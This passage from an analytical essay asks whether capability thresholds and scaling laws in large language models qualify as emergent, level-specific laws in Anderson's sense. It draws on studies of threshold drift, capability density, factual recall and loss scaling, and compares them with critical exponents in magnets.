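McKenzie suggests that "emergence" may be like Wittgenstein's example of "game", a word whose uses overlap without sharing one essential feature. That would explain why so many definitions remain in use, but it does not make them interchangeable. A developer who needs to know when a model will start to do something dangerous has good reason to watch for sharp gains, whatever produces them, and a memorised table of hazardous instructions could matter as much as a new internal variable. A scientist who cites Anderson is making a claim about how to understand the system. For that purpose, a threshold on a curve is at most a hint about where to look for the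 internal variable, which the scientist still has to find.

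## Whether a capability threshold behaves like a law

A threshold can be a useful regularity even if nobody has found the internal variable behind it. Engineers relied on the boiling point of water long before anybody knew that water consists of molecules. The claim that GPT-3 models begin to add three-digit numbers at about 13 billion parameters might be useful in the same way. We can test the claim against the four marks of a level-specific law, which introduces new variables, holds generally, is insensitive to lower-level detail, and is consistent with lower-level laws but hard to derive from them.

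### The variables in a threshold

The statement about GPT-3 has two variables, a test score and the number of parameters. No single parameter has a score, so the score passes the weaker test for a new variable, as pressure does. The parameter count is a plain sum, like a body's total mass. Anderson's stricter test is whether scientists need the variable to explain the phenomenon, and the score does badly on it.

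Explanations of how a network adds break the task into smaller steps. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer scientist who runs a public contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers, says such a network has to line up the matching digits, add each pair and pass on the carry. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) breaks addition down in a similar way. In its experiments on five-digit sums, a transformer learned each digit of the answer independently, and it had to add pairs of digits accurately before it could use carries accurately. In both explanations, the network's score is only the result being explained.

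### How far thresholds move

If capability thresholds followed a general law, each ability would emerge at roughly the same scale in different models. Wei and colleagues warn that the scale at which an ability emerges "is not an immutable property of the ability", and their data support this. Three-digit arithmetic appeared at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 and at 68 billion in LaMDA. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion scored above chance, although Google used less compute to train it. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM had better training text, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and that design choices such as splitting numbers into single digits may have helped. They don't know which difference mattered, because testing each one separately would have cost too much.

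Fine-tuning on written instructions at first seemed to work only in models with at least 68 billion parameters. Another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design, in which one part of the network processes the whole input and another generates the answer. OpenAI added training on human feedback, and human raters then preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of much larger models.

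The thresholds for tests of knowledge have fallen as well. Du and colleagues note that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, because it was trained on more text with better filtering. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025 State of AI in 10 Charts* (2025), the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU in 2022 was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion. A score of 60% is well above the level at which performance first exceeds chance, so the size needed to reach it is not an emergent scale in Wei and colleagues' sense. Still, that size fell 142-fold on the same test.

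Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this kind of drift across 29 open models and five tests, one of which was MMLU. They trained a family of small reference models and estimated how large a member of that family would have to be to match any given score. The reference models had at most about 800 million parameters, and most did no better than guessing, so the researchers used larger public models to learn how scores depend on loss. They then defined a model's capability density as

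density = (size of the reference model with the same score) / (the model's own size)

A model with 2 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3. The highest density among released models doubled about every 3.3 months. If that is right, the size needed for a given score halves just as fast and falls about 155-fold in two years, close to the 142-fold fall on MMLU. Both figures rely partly on MMLU, so they are not independent. Newer models may also have trained on text that resembles public test questions, which would raise their density without making them more capable in general.

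The densing law is a regularity, but its main variable is the calendar date. Xiao and colleagues say the rate of improvement depends on the choice of tests and reference models, and they found that it rose by 50% after the release of ChatGPT. Like Moore's law for computer chips, the densing law describes how fast an industry improves its products. If it holds, the size at which a model reaches a given score keeps changing.

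Papailiopoulos's contest is a small-scale example of a sharp threshold that later disappeared. Two AI coding tools built the first entries, which had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Several researchers then noticed that accuracy dropped sharply below about 800 parameters. Later entrants got past this "parameter cliff" by, among other things, storing each table of weights as the product of smaller tables. By April 2026, the smallest trained network had 62 parameters and got all 10,000 test sums right, and somebody had set the weights of a 10-parameter network by hand. *Infinity Machine* (2026), on an AI agent for research, reports a design with five parameters. The contest counts shared parameters only once and leaves out fixed codes for the position of each digit, so part of the method for adding is built into the network's design and isn't included in the parameter count.

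Comparing 62 parameters directly with GPT-3's 13 billion would be unfair, because the contest networks learn only addition, while GPT-3 learned it from the few sums scattered through its training text. But the contrast shows that the GPT-3 threshold has little to do with what addition requires and instead reflects how one training programme spread a network's capacity over everything else in the text.

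### Facts that resist compression

One kind of threshold, the model size needed to recall facts, has hardly moved. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on about 1,300 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Across 93 open models from 19 developers, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size. Within each grade, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, whose midpoint comes at a larger size for more obscure facts. Because the midpoints are spread out, the average of the seven curves is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale of size.

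Li then compared models of the same size but different release dates, using 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026. Accuracy improved by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with the 1.29 points the densing law predicts. A year of progress in design and training raised accuracy on these questions as much as making the model about a quarter larger. Under the densing law, it would have matched an elevenfold increase in size.

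Some of the regularity with size comes from how Li built the test. He sorted questions into grades by which of six models of increasing size could answer them, and he dropped the roughly 15% that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This seems less likely to have hidden an improvement over time. Individual models also fall far from the line. A Nemotron model with 70 billion parameters scored as if it had 490 billion, and Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion, scored as if it had 18 billion. Li attributes some models' low scores to their tendency to refuse to answer when unsure. The study is a preprint by a single author at a company, so others need to repeat it.

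Li argues that a model cannot infer an obscure founding year from other information, so it has to store the year. Picking one year out of about 500 plausible ones takes about 9 bits of information, and other researchers estimate that a transformer can store between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. A million such facts therefore need at least 2.5 to 4.5 million parameters, however good the training. A better method can, however, fit skills such as reasoning or following instructions into fewer parameters.

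These thresholds do well on generality and insensitivity to detail, but they fail the fourth mark because counting bits directly gives a lower limit on the size. Thresholds that come from exact-match scoring also fail it, since they follow from the loss curve. All thresholds are consistent with the level below, because none violates the arithmetic of the network.

That leaves thresholds such as GPT-3's 13 billion parameters for addition, which nobody can calculate from the network's design alone. They are hard to derive because they depend on many details, including the training text and how the model splits up numbers. Superconductivity, Anderson's example, is also hard to derive, but it behaves similarly in many different metals. A threshold that shifts with every change of training recipe is more like the result of a particular coin toss, which is hard to derive because it depends on the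 details of that toss.

### What magnets share

Defenders of capability thresholds have a good reply to the evidence that the thresholds move. Iron stops being a magnet at about 1,043 K and nickel at about 627 K, and mixing another metal into either one changes that temperature, but magnetism still has laws. GPT-3 and LaMDA might be like two different metals, each with its own critical point for addition.

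But physicists do not regard the critical temperature itself as the law. What iron and nickel have in common is how they behave close to it. Krakauer and colleagues mention that near a phase transition, an order parameter such as magnetisation follows a power law. For a magnet just below its critical temperature T꜀, the magnetisation M obeys

M ∝ (1 − T/T꜀)^β

Measurements put the exponent β at roughly 0.37 in both iron and nickel. Heating iron from 10 K to 1 K below its critical temperature reduces its magnetisation by a factor of about 2.3, and heating nickel from 6 K to 0.6 K below its own critical temperature has the same effect. The exponent depends on general features, such as the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the magnet, and hardly at all on the chemistry. If capability thresholds resembled critical points, scores on different tasks and in different model families would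 rise in the same way once models had passed them.

Du and colleagues come closest to showing something like this. Besides the three models described earlier, they trained 28 smaller ones from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens of text. They also read results for LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters from published plots. Within each set, the points for each test again fell on one curve when plotted against loss, except those for the largest LLaMA model early in training. The four tests with a tipping point also had it at about the same loss.

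Two of the four tests are collections of exam questions and the other two are the same word problems in English and Chinese, so the agreement among them is weaker than it looks. Du and colleagues argue that the other eight tests show no flat stretch because they are easier. They point to a reading test that is easier than MMLU but has the same multiple-choice format, on which scores improved from the start.

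Researchers have not agreed on the form of the curve after the threshold. Du and colleagues' definition of an emergent ability requires only that the score stay at chance until the loss falls to a critical value, then rise as the loss falls further. Snell and colleagues assumed a straight line. Xiao and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves, as did Li, with separate constants for each test or grade. An S-shape reveals little about the network, because every score has a floor at guessing and a ceiling at full marks, which is why Xiao and colleagues chose the curve.

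A better test would be to look for a shared exponent. Suppose that, just past the critical loss η, the score above chance grows as (η − L)^m. Du and colleagues' formula for loss at a fixed amount of text gives the critical size N꜀, and for models slightly larger than that,

η − L ≈ α × (η − L∞) × (N − N꜀)/N꜀

The score therefore grows with the same exponent m when plotted against either loss or size. A better training recipe would change N꜀ but, if the formula still held, would not change m. Different model families could therefore share m, as iron and nickel share β. Du and colleagues did not fit such an exponent. Researchers could fit one using closely spaced checkpoints and very large test sets, but a score that bends gradually, without a definite starting point, would have no m to measure.

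### What follows from "can add"

Another defence of thresholds is that gradual change underneath does not rule out a new description. Physicists define temperature from the motion of molecules, and Anderson's molecules lose their inversion gradually. The test is whether the new description supports further generalisations. Temperature predicts which way heat will flow between two bodies, whatever they are made of. Handedness also supports generalisations. Anderson points out that chemists who make sugar by an ordinary reaction close to equilibrium get, on average, as many left-handed molecules as right-handed ones, whereas an organism makes only one kind. A large surplus of one hand is therefore a clue to where the sugar came from, even though the definition of handedness doesn't mention organisms.

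Knowing that a model can do three-digit addition lets us predict little else about it. The largest GPT-3 model got most three-digit sums right but only about a quarter of four-digit ones. Skill at addition also doesn't imply other abilities, since a 62-parameter network adds ten-digit numbers without a mistake but cannot write a sentence.

The label also does not distinguish between ways of adding. There are a million pairs of three-digit numbers if one allows leading zeros. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) trained transformers on 4,000 of these sums, or 0.4%. Most methods failed to generalise to the rest, but a transformer with one architectural change, called a logical mask, did much better. A network that has seen most of the million sums might earn the same score as one that learned the rule from 4,000. "Uses a carry" would be a more informative description, because it predicts that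 the network will handle sums it has never seen and that its mistakes will cluster where carries occur.

On the other side, there is some evidence that one score can predict others. In Du and colleagues' experiment, models began to beat chance on MMLU and to solve word problems at about the same point. In Li's test, scores on the third grade of obscurity alone rank models almost exactly as scores on the whole test do (rank correlation 0.965). But these predictions work because the scores depend on a common cause, which is the model's loss in the first case and largely its size in the second. Crossing a threshold roughly indicates the value of that variable, and the predictions come from the variable rather than the threshold.

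Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody yet has a theory of which tasks a model will master just by getting larger and which require a change in its internal structure. Until someone has one, each threshold remains a separate fact about one task and one family of models.

### The scaling law for loss

If loss plays the part of temperature, the formula that governs loss is a better candidate for a law than any threshold. Its usual form takes account of both the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

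L = E + a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model or how long its training, because language is partly unpredictable. The other terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), DeepMind fitted the constants in 2022 by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Xiao and colleagues used the same formula, without E, for the loss on answers to test questions, in models with as few as 5 million parameters.

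Loss is a property of the whole model, and the formula applies to many families, so it has the first two marks. It also supports a further generalisation. Compute is proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed amount of it has to choose between a larger model and more text. The loss is lowest when

α × a × N^(−α) = β × b × D^(−β)

If α and β are about equal, the best ratio of text (D) to model size (N) is the same at every scale, so a developer who doubles the size of a model should also double the text. DeepMind concluded that earlier models had trained on too little text. Its Chinchilla model, which was smaller than Gopher but trained on more text, outperformed it.

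The formula also helps explain why thresholds move. In Wei and colleagues' table, knowledge across 26 MMLU subjects emerges at 280 billion parameters for Gopher, and across 30 subjects at 70 billion for Chinchilla. Both thresholds are rough, but one would expect a drop if the score depends on loss and a smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more text.

Insensitivity to detail is more doubtful, because the form of the law persists while its constants change with design and training. In one experiment in *Infinity Machine*, an AI agent searched for a better language model with at most 20 million parameters. A scoring program retrained every candidate on one billion tokens from the same collection, so any gain had to come from the design or the training recipe. The loss on web text fell from 1.3376 to 1.2716 bits per byte, closing about a quarter of the gap to OpenAI's 124-million-parameter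 GPT-2, which scored 1.0658. A scaling law fitted to the first recipe would not have predicted this gain.

The law of sound in crystals also keeps its form while its constants vary, but the constants in the loss formula depend on the text as well as the network. E describes how unpredictable a particular collection of writing is, so its value would be different for computer code than for novels.

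Even N is ambiguous in some newer designs, such as mixture-of-experts models, where only some of the parameters are active for any given token. Li found that the total number of parameters predicted these models' factual knowledge better than the active number did, explaining 67% of the variation in accuracy compared with 41%. The active number might be the better predictor of other abilities, such as reasoning. Du and colleagues did not test this type of model. They cite a study in which models with equal pre-training loss but different architectures performed differently after fine-tuning, so loss does not measure everything that matters about a model.

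The fourth mark remains an open question. Developers still fit the exponents to data. Li cites an attempt to explain scaling laws from word frequencies, and Shu and colleagues' theory works from infinite limits. If either predicted the exponents for a new design, the scaling law would be like fluid dynamics for a thin gas, which is useful at its own level but fairly easy to derive from the level below.

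Krakauer and colleagues treat a power law that holds at every size as a baseline, and a change of exponent at some size as possible evidence that a system has reorganised. The constants in the loss formula stay the same as models grow, which is why the formula is valuable to developers. By this standard, their constancy suggests that size has brought no new organisation, or at least none large enough to show up in an average over all text.
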